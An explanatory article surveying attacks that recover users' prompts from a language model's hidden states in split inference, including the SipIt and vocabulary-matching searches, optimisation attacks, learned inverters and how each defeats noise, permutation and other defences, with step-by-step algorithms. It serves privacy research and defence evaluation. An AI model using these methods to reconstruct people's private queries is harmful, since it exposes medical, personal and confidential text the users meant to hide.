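# Recovering a user's text from a language model's perturbed hidden states: quotation tests, learned inversion and adaptive evaluation

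## What the server receives and what a defence changes

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. The most capable models need more memory and computing power than a phone or laptop has, so most people send their text to a provider, whose servers run the model and return the answer. The provider can read all the text they send. Roopa and Roopa (2026) point out in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* that the host holds a copy of the input for at least as long as the request lasts, whether it is a customer record, a medical note or an internal document.

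A language model's first step turns words into lists of numbers, and every later step works on numbers alone. Several research groups have therefore proposed running the first step, or the first few, on the user's device and sending the server only the resulting numbers. The words can be recovered from unaltered numbers, so the device first changes them in ways meant to hide the words while still letting the model answer. Researchers call recovering the text from the numbers *inversion*.

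### One query on its way through a model

When a user sends the query "Can Maria Keller stop taking lithium?", a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. If every word has its own entry, the query has seven tokens, including the question mark. Qwen3.8-27B, the model in Roopa and Roopa's experiments, has a table of 248,320 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and each row holds 5,120 numbers. A token's row is its *embedding*, the vector that represents it before the first layer. The lookup turns the query into seven vectors.

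The vectors then pass through the model's layers (64 in Qwen3.8-27B). Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, write one step as h_j = L_j(h_{j−1}), where h_0 is the stack of embeddings and L_j is the j-th layer. Each layer consists of an attention step, which lets each position use information from other positions, and a small network that processes each position separately. A *hidden state* is the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer, so the seven-token query about Maria Keller has seven hidden states after each layer. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden states by an output matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores at the final position into probabilities. A decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick a token, perhaps "No", and appends it to the text. The procedure repeats until the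 model produces an end marker.

Attention in models of this kind runs in one direction, so the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. This makes token-by-token search possible. The first state depends on the first token alone, and an attacker who already has the first three tokens faces only one unknown in the fourth state. The state at the last position depends on the entire query. The attack in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses this to generate the user's prompt from a single 2,048-number state of the model LLaMA 3.2 1B.

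### Dividing the model between device and server

Split inference runs a model's first step or first layers on the user's device and the rest on a server. In Fan and Wang's system, the device looks up the embeddings, applies the first few layers (five in most of their experiments) and sends the resulting hidden states to the server. The server applies the remaining layers, computes the probabilities and selects the next token. Roopa and Roopa leave only the embedding lookup on the device. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), the device keeps the embedding table and the earliest layers and sends the resulting states.

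The arrangement suits vendors because most of the model stays on their machines and the user's device does little of the work. It appeals to users because no raw text crosses the network, but this gives them little protection. The embedding table of an open-weight model is public, so anyone who receives an embedding can find the matching row. States from deeper in the model are only slightly safer. Fan and Wang attacked unaltered states from the fifth layer, using general questions and messages from patients to doctors. They recovered between 98% and 100% of the tokens in the original queries across six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and 92% on Falcon3-1B, the most resistant model they tried.

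The scheme does not protect the answer, which the server generates and can read. If the reply to the example begins "Ms Keller should not stop lithium suddenly", the operator learns the name and the drug without any attack. Roopa and Roopa note that the length of the prompt, the number of generated tokens and the timing of the request also remain visible.

### What the operator of the server has to work with

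Most work on the subject assumes an *honest-but-curious* server, whose operator runs the computation correctly but tries to reconstruct the query from the data the server normally receives. Fan and Wang assume the operator also has all the model's weights, including those of the layers that run on the device. This is a natural assumption if the model is open-weight or the provider built it.

The operator also has time to attack the vectors it receives. *OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes a server that logs every vector and has unbounded computing power. An attack may need little of that power. Fan and Wang's attack on an 8-billion-parameter model took about seven minutes per query on one consumer graphics card. With public weights, an attacker can also prepare in advance by running chosen texts through the model and recording the states. The side-channel study generated 2.68 million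 pairs of prompts and states this way to train a learned inverter, a model that predicts the text from the states.

A defence adds software that alters the states, and papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows about it. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, let the attacker know every weight of their defence. Cao and colleagues withhold only a *secret key*, random values that only the user's device holds and that determine how it alters the states. Roopa and Roopa distinguish a passive attacker, who only watches the traffic, from an active one, who can submit inputs and see what the client software outputs. The active attacker is realistic because a provider must ship the software to its users and can install a copy itself.

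The attacker's access to the model affects the results even without a defence. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, attacked GPT-2 models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new text. An attacker with only the public version of the device's layers recovered 13.71% of 32-token passages without an error, while one with the fine-tuned layers recovered 20.23%.

### What a defence changes

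A *perturbed state* is a hidden state or embedding that a defence has altered before the server receives it. The defences fall into three families.

- **Random noise.** The device adds random numbers to each vector, often in an amount that differential privacy (a mathematical bound on how much an output may reveal about its input) prescribes; Li, Li and Yang (2026), in *HiddenEcho*, measured how such noise grows as it passes through the layers and spoils the answers.
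- **Perturbations the model ignores.** The device moves each vector a long way, but only in directions that barely alter the model's predictions, which is the idea behind OSNIP.
- **Secret transformations.** The device replaces each embedding with another by a fixed, hidden one-to-one rule, a design that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs*, compare to a massive Caesar cipher on tokens.

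Real systems mix them. OSNIP chooses directions that the model ignores and makes the choice depend on the user's key.

Fully homomorphic encryption offers a different kind of guarantee. The device encrypts the embeddings, the server computes on them without decrypting them, and the device decrypts the result. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the prompt and everything the server computes from it stay encrypted, while the weights, the prompt's length and the running time are public. The server has no readable states to invert, so an attacker would have to break encryption that rests on a well-studied mathematical problem.

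Encrypted inference is slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input with Llama-3-8B on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for 128 private tokens to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts encrypted inference with full language models at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, is also slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such system, PUMA, took about five minutes per generated token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Perturbed states are attractive because the server can process them at nearly normal speed.

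### Measuring whether the answers survive

*Utility* is how well the defended model (the model together with the mechanism that alters its hidden states) still does its work. Accuracy on a set of questions is the simplest measure. Roopa and Roopa tested Qwen3.8-27B on 1,490 multiple-choice questions and found that their defence lowered its accuracy from 82.3% to 80.7%. With the defence, 68 correct answers became wrong and 45 wrong answers became correct.

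*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

The *KL divergence* compares two sets of output probabilities directly. If P(v) is the probability that the original model gives to token v, and Q(v) the probability that the defended model gives to it, then

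KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) ),

with the sum running over the vocabulary and the result in units called nats. Suppose that the original model gives "No" 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1, and the defended model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats. Identical outputs give zero. Accuracy would register no change here, since "No" stays the likelier answer in both cases. Cao and colleagues train their defence to keep this quantity small.

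### Measuring what leaks

The *token recovery rate* is the share of the input's tokens that the attack gets right. *Exact match* is the share of inputs that the attack recovers without any errors. With the public layers of GPT-2, Politis and Pappas recovered 94.20% of tokens but only 13.71% of whole passages. Independent token errors would explain most of this gap, since a 32-token passage would then be recovered intact with probability 0.942^32, or about 15%. For a 128-token passage, the probability would be about 0.05%, although about 94% of the tokens would still be correct. A low exact match on long inputs is therefore weak evidence of privacy.

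A low token recovery rate does not necessarily mean that an attack recovered meaningful text, because unrelated prompts also share tokens. *SpliTEE* (2026) gives this caution about an attack whose reconstructions had 12.72% of their tokens correct.

The harm depends on which words the attacker recovers, which neither number measures. An attacker who recovers "Can Maria Keller stop taking … ?" has six tokens of seven but lacks the drug. One who recovers only "Maria Keller" has two of seven, but has learned that this person is the subject of a query to a medical service. A third, who reconstructs "Is it safe to come off lithium?", gets few tokens in the right place but knows what the question was about. Li, Yao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the similarity between the recovered and original texts passes a threshold. Their example of a similarity score, ROUGE-L, is based on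 the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in order, so it would undervalue the paraphrase about lithium. In the attribute inference attack that Li, Li and Yang define, the attacker doesn't recover the text at all, but trains a classifier to predict a sensitive attribute of the user directly from the perturbed embeddings.

Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each state with a private decoy from earlier traffic. It held exact match to 1.48% or less, but the attack still recovered between 48% and 66% of the personal names in the passages. Noorbakhsh and colleagues aim to hide sensitive terms even if common words leak. They score medical terms, legal entities and identifiers separately from common words, because they think an attacker who learns only the grammatical frame of a question has learned little.

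All these figures also depend on the attacker. A *static attacker* uses a standard attack that ignores the defence. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defence works and builds the attack around it. Roopa and Roopa report results for both attackers against their own system. On 96 short prompts, 59.7% of the tokens no longer matched their original rows in the embedding table, so a static lookup failed on most of them. An attacker who could run a defence of the same type on chosen inputs recovered all 2,794 tokens. But in *SpliTEE*, which adds differential-privacy noise, the attacker who allowed for the noise did only slightly better than the one who ignored it.

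### Why usefulness and secrecy pull against each other

For all three families, the question is what stops the server from reading the query if its model can answer from the perturbed states.

Fan and Wang's test of random noise shows how hard it is to hide a query without ruining the answer. In their example, a user asks why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies and roller coasters. With moderate noise, the model answered sensibly, but the attack recovered the query almost word for word. With noise ten times stronger on their scale, the reconstruction was gibberish, but the model replied about the profitability of an investment.

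Noorbakhsh and colleagues state part of the problem as an inequality, I(A; y) ≤ I(A; x), where x is the query, A the perturbed states, y the next token and I mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds because the device computes A from x alone, and it means the states must reveal at least as much about the query as about the next token. This minimum is low. A yes-or-no answer to the question about lithium carries at most one bit, while seven tokens from a vocabulary of 248,320 could carry up to about 125 bits, though real sentences carry fewer because their words are partly predictable. A defence could in principle let the one bit through and hold back the rest.

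The device does not know in advance which part of the text the answer will depend on. People ask a general-purpose model to translate a letter, correct its spelling or summarise it, and for such requests nearly every word matters.

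## Recovering text by testing one token at a time

Without a defence, an attacker with the model's weights can recover every word of the query from the hidden states. The attacker guesses a token, computes the state it would produce, and compares that with the state the device sent. This works only if different texts produce different states.

### Why different texts produce different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost every model of the usual design, the function from prompts to hidden states is *injective*, meaning that it never sends two different prompts to the same hidden state. This is not obvious, because several steps inside a model can turn different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for instance, rescales vectors, so two vectors that differ only in length can come out identical.

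Write r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last position of a prompt s, where θ stands for all the model's weights. The theorem covers models with one-way attention, a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. Training must start from random weights whose distribution has a density, such as a Gaussian, and run for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series gives its value near each point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but a function with a kink does not. Under these assumptions, with probability one,

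s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts within the length limit.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one example of weights that separate the prompts, using an attention head that attends to the first token where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last state. The number of possible prompts is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once. It also holds after training, because a gradient step does not map a set of weights that has volume to one that has none.

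"With probability one" refers to the random draw of the starting weights, not to the prompts or the attacker's luck. A point picked at random in a square could land exactly on a given curve, but the probability is zero. The theorem rules out accidents of this kind, but someone could still make two tokens indistinguishable by deliberately giving them the same embedding.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers. The last state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 32 bits each, while a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 7,700 tokens there are more possible sequences than possible last states, so some sequences must share a last state, though nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody would send. This limit does not apply to the full set of states, one for each position, because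 each state only has to identify one new token.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last states of about five billion pairs. No pair was closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and appended every vocabulary token to each. They reported comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model in this test, again without finding a collision.

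Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, breaks the assumption of smoothness. But the group still found no collisions in three models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and the smallest distance in the final layer was 1.5 to 5 times larger than at full precision.

### SipIt, a search with a proof

The same paper turns the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the observed states of every position at one layer.

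1. Begin at the first position with an empty recovered text.
2. Append a candidate token to the recovered text, run the result through the model up to the chosen layer and take the state at the current position.
3. Compare this state with the observed one. If the distance is within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise cross the candidate out and try another.
4. Stop when every position has a token.

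To recover "Can Maria Keller stop taking lithium?", the attacker first tries single tokens until "Can" reproduces the first hidden state. The attacker then tries "Can the", "Can you" and so on until "Can Maria" reproduces the second.

With T positions and a vocabulary of |V| entries, the search needs at most T·|V| trials. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries, the maximum is 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 trials. Guessing the whole prompt at once could take up to 50,257²⁰ trials, or about 10⁹⁴. The attacker can test one token at a time because attention is one-way, so each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position.

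In practice, the search time depends on the order in which candidates are tested. SipIt replaces the unknown token with a vector it can adjust freely, and moves that vector along the gradient, the direction that brings the computed state closer to the observed one. It then tests the nearest vocabulary entry it has not yet ruled out. Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them sentences and 10 random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing candidates in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient method for finding prompts, recovered none of the texts.

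A second theorem covers perturbed states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two different tokens would produce at a given position after the same preceding text. If a perturbation e moves the observed state by less than half of this,

‖e‖ < Δ/2,

at every position, SipIt still recovers the whole text within T·|V| trials. The reason is simple geometry. The perturbed state lies less than Δ/2 from the true token's state, and since every other candidate is at least Δ from the true one, it lies more than Δ/2 from all of them.

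A defence must therefore move at least one state by half the gap or more to escape the theorem, but this doesn't make the text safe. The condition covers the worst case, where the perturbation points straight from the true candidate to its closest rival, and random noise seldom does. In a state of 768 numbers, independent noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about 28σ, but its component in any one direction is typically about σ. Matching to the nearest candidate can therefore still find the right token when the noise is much longer than Δ/2.

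The practical test of SipIt's robustness used models with 4-bit weights. On 50 ten-token prompts, SipIt recovered all the text from Mistral-7B in 112 seconds on average and from Llama-3.1-8B in 549 seconds. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary in both models, so Llama, which has the larger vocabulary, needed proportionally more trials. The prompts were short, and rounding weights is a mild disturbance compared with a perturbation designed to hide text.

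SipIt needs the hidden state at every position. In split inference, the server receives all of these states because it needs them to continue the computation. The injectivity theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient search for an attacker who has only that state.

### Matching against the vocabulary

Earlier in 2025, a different group, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, had shown that this type of search works on larger models without any proof of injectivity. They presented it as the vocabulary-matching attack in *Hidden No More* (2025) at the machine-learning conference ICML, and described the experiments in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025).

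Their attacker scores a candidate by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the computed and observed states. It can't require an exact match, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. Instead, it accepts the first candidate whose distance falls below a threshold, or the closest candidate if none does. The attacker tunes this threshold beforehand on 50 prompts.

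The attack orders the candidates by a language model's predictions of the next token. This cuts the average number of trials per position from half the vocabulary to about 100, and the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. Nikolaou and colleagues write that this attack must score the whole vocabulary before it commits to a token, but the published algorithm stops at the first candidate below the threshold. The attack and SipIt differ more in how they order candidates. Ordering by predictions favours ordinary prose, while SipIt, which orders by gradients, also recovered random strings.

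Thomas and colleagues attacked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. They used 1,000 web texts of at most 50 tokens, published after the models' training cutoffs. The attack recovered every text exactly from Gemma at all six layers. On Llama it did so up to layer 16, then recovered 99.9% of the texts at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few errors came mainly from stray formatting characters and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high", where the predictions ranked a wrong token first and its distance fell below the threshold. Testing the full vocabulary would remove these errors but take more computation.

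They then altered Gemma in several ways to see whether the search would fail. The table gives the ROUGE-L similarity between the recovered and original texts, where 1.00 means full recovery. It also gives each altered model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics, as a share of the unaltered model's score.

| Alteration | ROUGE-L of recovered text | LiveBench score |
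|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 101.4% |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 5.8% |
| Random embedding before the text | 0.93 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 92.2% |

The stronger noise destroyed the model's usefulness but left the text largely readable. The scores above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. Each ROUGE-L value is the highest among the six layers, which is the right choice for a warning but overstates the leak at the other layers. A split-inference server receives states from only one layer, where recovery could be worse.

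### Giving each server only some of the positions

If the attacker lacks the states at some positions, they must guess all the tokens since the last known one together to match the next visible state, so a gap of g tokens takes up to |V|^g trials. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a defence. It divides the computation among several servers so that each holds the states of only some positions, and it leaves the values of those states unaltered.

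Each server takes runs of c neighbouring positions that begin δ positions apart. With c = 2 and δ = 6, the first server holds positions 1, 2, 7, 8 and so on. It knows tokens 1 and 2, but to match the state at position 7 its operator must guess tokens 3 to 7 together. In Thomas and colleagues' worked example with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, that takes about 10²⁷ trials, or more than 30 billion years at one trial per nanosecond. Other servers compute the attention between positions from still smaller shares.

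Cascade assumes honest-but-curious operators who know all the weights. It also relies on them not pooling their shares, since together they hold all the states the ordinary attack needs. Splitting the states therefore gives no protection if one provider runs every server, so the user has to find independent operators. An experiment with an eight-way split used 18 machines. A 128-token input to the small model BERT-Base took 0.74 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds without protection and 33.9 seconds under PUMA's multi-party computation.

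Thomas and colleagues claim statistical security, based on the failure of the attacks they tried, but no cryptographic guarantee. They trained a version of Gemma to fill in the missing tokens from the states after the first layer. Its ROUGE-L was 0.70 with single positions spread over four servers and 0.22 with runs of eight positions spread over eight servers. Longer runs help against this attack, but they also reveal more consecutive text to each server, which starts from the embeddings of its own positions and can effectively read those tokens. With runs of eight, the server that holds positions 1 to 8 would receive the entire seven-token query about Maria Keller if nothing else preceded it in the prompt.

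### Searching among vectors instead of tokens

SipIt tests a real token after each adjustment of its free vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a program that tests tokens only after it has finished adjusting the vector. At each position, the program places an arbitrary vector after the recovered text, computes the resulting state and adjusts the vector to reduce the mean squared difference from the observed state. After at most K adjustments, it tests the C vocabulary entries closest to the vector, starting with the nearest. It keeps the first that reproduces the observed state, or the nearest entry if none does.

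They tried three settings on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, with the first ten tokens of web documents as the texts to recover.

| Adjustments K | Candidate window C | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider window, but they also doubled the number of adjustments and used a smaller sample. In a separate run with the window fixed at 2,000 tokens, exact match rose from about 14% with 250 adjustments to 84% with 2,000 adjustments, so the extra adjustments probably account for much of the gain. A window of 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the final step comes close to trying every token. On the same 100 prompts, the two stronger settings reached 73% and 96%, taking 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token, while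 SipIt reached 100% in 0.65 seconds per token.

The slower method is more useful because its errors show which tokens are hard to recover. Of 542 wrong tokens in 450 prompts, 417 were word pieces that begin with a space, and the most frequent failures were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Such common tokens are close together in the embedding table, so a small error in the vector is enough to select a neighbouring token. Names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the method recovered them much more reliably. In the query about Maria Keller, the words an attacker would most want are therefore among the easier ones to recover. The method also produces a loss signal that an attacker can use to tell failed recoveries from good ones, as the section on test design explains.

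An attacker can also optimise the whole prompt at once. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, considered systems such as PETALS, in which volunteers each run a few layers of a large model and pass the results on. One volunteer is curious and records the states that arrive. Let A be these states, F the layers before the attacker's and E(t) the embedding of token t. The attacker looks for vectors v₁, v₂, … that minimise

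‖F(v) − A‖² + λ · Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖².

The first term pulls the computed states towards the observed ones. On its own it leads to false solutions, because many vectors that correspond to no text produce nearly the same states in a deep model. The second term, with weight λ, keeps every vector close to some real token. The attacker then works through the positions from left to right. At each one, they test the ten tokens nearest to the optimised vector and ten that a smaller language model predicts from the text so far, and keep the token whose state matches best.

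On 150 airline reviews, with 60 layers of Llama-65B between the text and the attacker, the method recovered 88.4% of the tokens, while the best earlier method recovered 22.8%. Without the second term and the matching step, its accuracy was 38.5%. It completely recovered only 66% of key nouns and names, because a name that spans several tokens counts only if every token is right. When Qu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the transmitted states, accuracy was still 79.5%, while the perplexity of the generated text rose to 14.2. Rounding the states to 4 bits reduced recovery sharply but raised perplexity to 28.3.

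Qu and colleagues prove that testing every vocabulary token at each position would recover the prompt perfectly, but they use optimisation because they consider the full search too computationally demanding. The vocabulary-matching attack needs only about 100 trials per position on smaller models, so an attacker who has the exact weights may have little need for the free vectors. Optimisation is more useful to an attacker who knows only part of the weights.

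### Where the search fails

All these methods compute states for guessed text, so the attacker needs the layers that run on the device. The attack can still work well if the attacker doesn't know those layers exactly. Qu and colleagues attacked models with private adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user trains to customise a public model. Their program alternated between recovering the prompt and adjusting its estimate of the adapters, and it got 85.4% of the tokens right on Guanaco-65B, a customised Llama. If the device's layers are entirely private, an outsider who intercepts the traffic cannot compute states for the candidates.

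A large perturbation can make the wrong candidate the nearest one. The mistake then spreads, because the attacker computes all later states from a text that contains the wrong token. But even a large perturbation does not protect the text if it follows a fixed rule that the attacker knows, because the attacker can apply the same rule to each candidate before comparing states. Random noise prevents this, since the attacker may know its distribution but cannot reproduce the particular numbers that the device drew. Cao and colleagues used vocabulary matching to test OSNIP, whose perturbations are large by design. The results are in the section on perturbations that leave the answers unchanged.

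A secret transformation also stops the plain search, because the attacker can compute each candidate's original state but not the altered version needed for the comparison. The protection depends on how much the transformation leaves intact. Shuffling the numbers within each state, for instance, preserves their values, and Thomas and colleagues defeated it by sorting both states before comparing them. If the transformation stays the same across queries, an attacker who can collect altered states together with the text behind them can also learn from those pairs.

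## Training a model to turn hidden states back into text

Token-by-token search requires running the device's layers for every guess, and it fails when the attacker cannot compute the states that the guesses would produce. A *learned inverter* avoids both problems if the attacker can run their own text through the same layers or the same client software. The attacker collects the resulting states with their tokens, trains a model to predict the tokens from the states, and applies it to the states that the victim's device sends.

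### The algorithm

1. Choose a collection of public text, such as Wikipedia articles, and split it into tokens.
2. Run the text through the layers that the victim's device uses, and record the state at every position.
3. Store each state with the token at its position. These are the *state-token pairs*.
4. Train a model, the inverter, to predict the token from the state.
5. When the victim's states arrive, run them through the inverter and read off its predictions.

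Write hₙ for the state in the n-th pair, tₙ for its token, and p_φ(v | h) for the probability that an inverter with weights φ gives to the vocabulary entry v when its input is h. Training on N pairs minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln p_φ(tₙ | hₙ).

A pair adds 0.105 to the sum if the inverter gives the true token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Gradient descent adjusts φ to reduce the average. Language model training uses the same kind of loss, so the attacker can use standard software.

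The inverter scores every vocabulary entry in one pass, so the attacker doesn't have to search the vocabulary. The vocabulary-matching attack, by comparison, runs the device's layers on about 100 candidates per position. With an inverter, the attacker does the heavy computation once, in steps 2 and 4, and can then read any number of queries with little computation for each.

Step 2 also works without the weights, as long as the attacker can submit text and see the resulting states. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, set up their attack this way on PETALS, a system in which volunteers each run a few layers. Their attacker submits text through the ordinary client software and also volunteers a machine that runs some of the later layers. Just as it receives other users' states, that machine receives the states of the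 attacker's own text, which the attacker can pair with the tokens that produced them without seeing the weights of the layers in between.

If a defence alters the states, the attacker can apply it in step 2 and train on the altered states. The sections on random noise and on secret keys cover how well that works.

### How many pairs a public corpus provides

Each token in a text has its own hidden state at each layer, so a 500-token article gives 500 pairs of state and token per layer. An attacker who runs 100,000 such articles through GPT-2 gets 50 million pairs per layer. In the largest GPT-2 that Luo and colleagues attacked, each state has 1,280 numbers, so at four bytes per number the states from one layer take up 256 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

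Luo and colleagues found that about 200 examples of each token are enough to train a strong classifier. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that means 50,257 × 200, or about 10 million pairs. A corpus of 50 million tokens of ordinary text would still have too few examples of many tokens, because some tokens appear far more often than others. By Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for word frequencies, the r-th most common token appears 1/r times as often as the most common one. In this corpus, it would appear about 4.4 million / r times, so only the 22,000 or so most common tokens would reach 200 examples. The corpus would need about 115 million tokens for the rarest token to reach 200.

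An attacker who lacks enough training text can also use random tokens. Repeating every vocabulary entry 200 times and shuffling the result gives about 20,000 sequences of 500 tokens, and the model computes a hidden state for each token even though the sequences are meaningless. Luo and colleagues found that states from random sequences resemble those from real text in early layers but become less similar in later ones.

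The number of training examples depends on what the inverter takes as input. If it takes all the states of a text at once, the same corpus gives 100,000 examples instead of 50 million.

### Reading one state at a time

The inverter of Luo and colleagues is a classifier, a plain six-layer network that takes a single state and returns a probability for every vocabulary entry. It might seem that one state is not enough, since the state at position i depends on all the tokens up to i. To see how strong this dependence is, they ran two sentences through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 that differed only in the fourth word, "dog" in one and "cat" in the other. After the first layer, the states differed greatly at the fourth position but only slightly at later ones, although attention carries the change forward. They describe the state as

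hᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where g(tᵢ) comes from the current token and is much larger than ε, the contribution of the text before it. States of the same token therefore form a cluster, and the classifier learns where the clusters lie.

When the training and test text came from the same collection, the classifier recovered more than 90% of the tokens at every layer tested in Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2, GPT-2 and BERT. The largest of these models, Phi-3.5, has 3.8 billion parameters. Accuracy was lower in deeper layers because the clusters spread out and overlap there.

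The classifier predicts each token independently. If it misidentifies "Maria" in the query about lithium, it can still identify "Keller" and "lithium" correctly, whereas a wrong token in a token-by-token search corrupts every later comparison. Its accuracy also doesn't fall as the text gets longer. But it can't use neighbouring words to settle a doubtful case.

Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who can collect only one example of each vocabulary entry. The attacker first matches each of the victim's states to the nearest example, then trains a classifier using the matches that appear reliable as additional examples. A separate language model fills the gaps by choosing among the five nearest tokens at each position. The attack recovered more than half of the tokens from early layers but far fewer from late ones. In GPT-2, the nearest example alone gave the right token 77% of the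 time at layer 2 and 11% of the time at layer 30.

### Writing the text from all the states

An inverter can instead take the whole sequence of states and generate the text word by word. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, treat this as translation, with the states as the foreign language. They use T5-base, an encoder-decoder model common in translation work, and add a small module that converts each state to the vector size T5 accepts. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

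L(φ) = −Σₖ ln p_φ(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, h₁, …, h_T).

Each prediction now depends on all the states and on the words before it. During training those words come from the original text, but during the attack they are the inverter's own guesses, so one mistake can lead to another.

Dong and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain what such an inverter does well. The most probable text x for the observed states h is the one that maximises p(h | x) · p(x), and p(x) reflects the text the inverter trained on. The inverter therefore writes fluent sentences and does best on text that resembles its training data. Unlike the classifier, which returns one token per state, it can also leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a long prompt.

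The main measure of recovery was *token F1*, which combines the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original with the share of original tokens that occur in the recovered text. It runs from 0 to 100 and ignores word order. T5 was trained on short instructions to recover text from the middle-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. On similar instructions, which averaged 26 tokens, it scored an F1 of 96.9 and recovered 61.4% of the prompts exactly. On a collection whose prompts averaged 177 tokens, it scored 72.9 and recovered none exactly.

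For longer prompts, T5 trained on NoRobots, a public set of about 9,500 general instructions and answers, reached an F1 of 81.6 on mental-health questions of around 1,000 tokens. With more training, F1 rose to 88.8 on Llama-3-8B and reached 90.8 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. The larger model has wider states, which may retain more of the text.

Shu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs*, use two models. The first maps the hidden states back towards the space of token embeddings, and the second, a version of GPT-2, writes text from the result. From the states after the 20th layer, their inverter recovered word for word a sentence about making boats at the weekend. It turned "deep sea or fresh water ?" into "water borne or deep sea?", which reveals the subject but has the wrong word in most positions.

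### One vector for the whole text

Work on inverting vectors back into text began with *sentence embeddings*, single vectors that represent whole texts and help search engines find similar documents. As Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Song and Raghunathan showed in 2020 that an attacker can recover words from such a vector, though not their order. In 2021, InvBERT inverted the vectors that BERT computes for each token. In 2023, Morris and colleagues published Vec2Text, which reconstructs whole passages from one vector.

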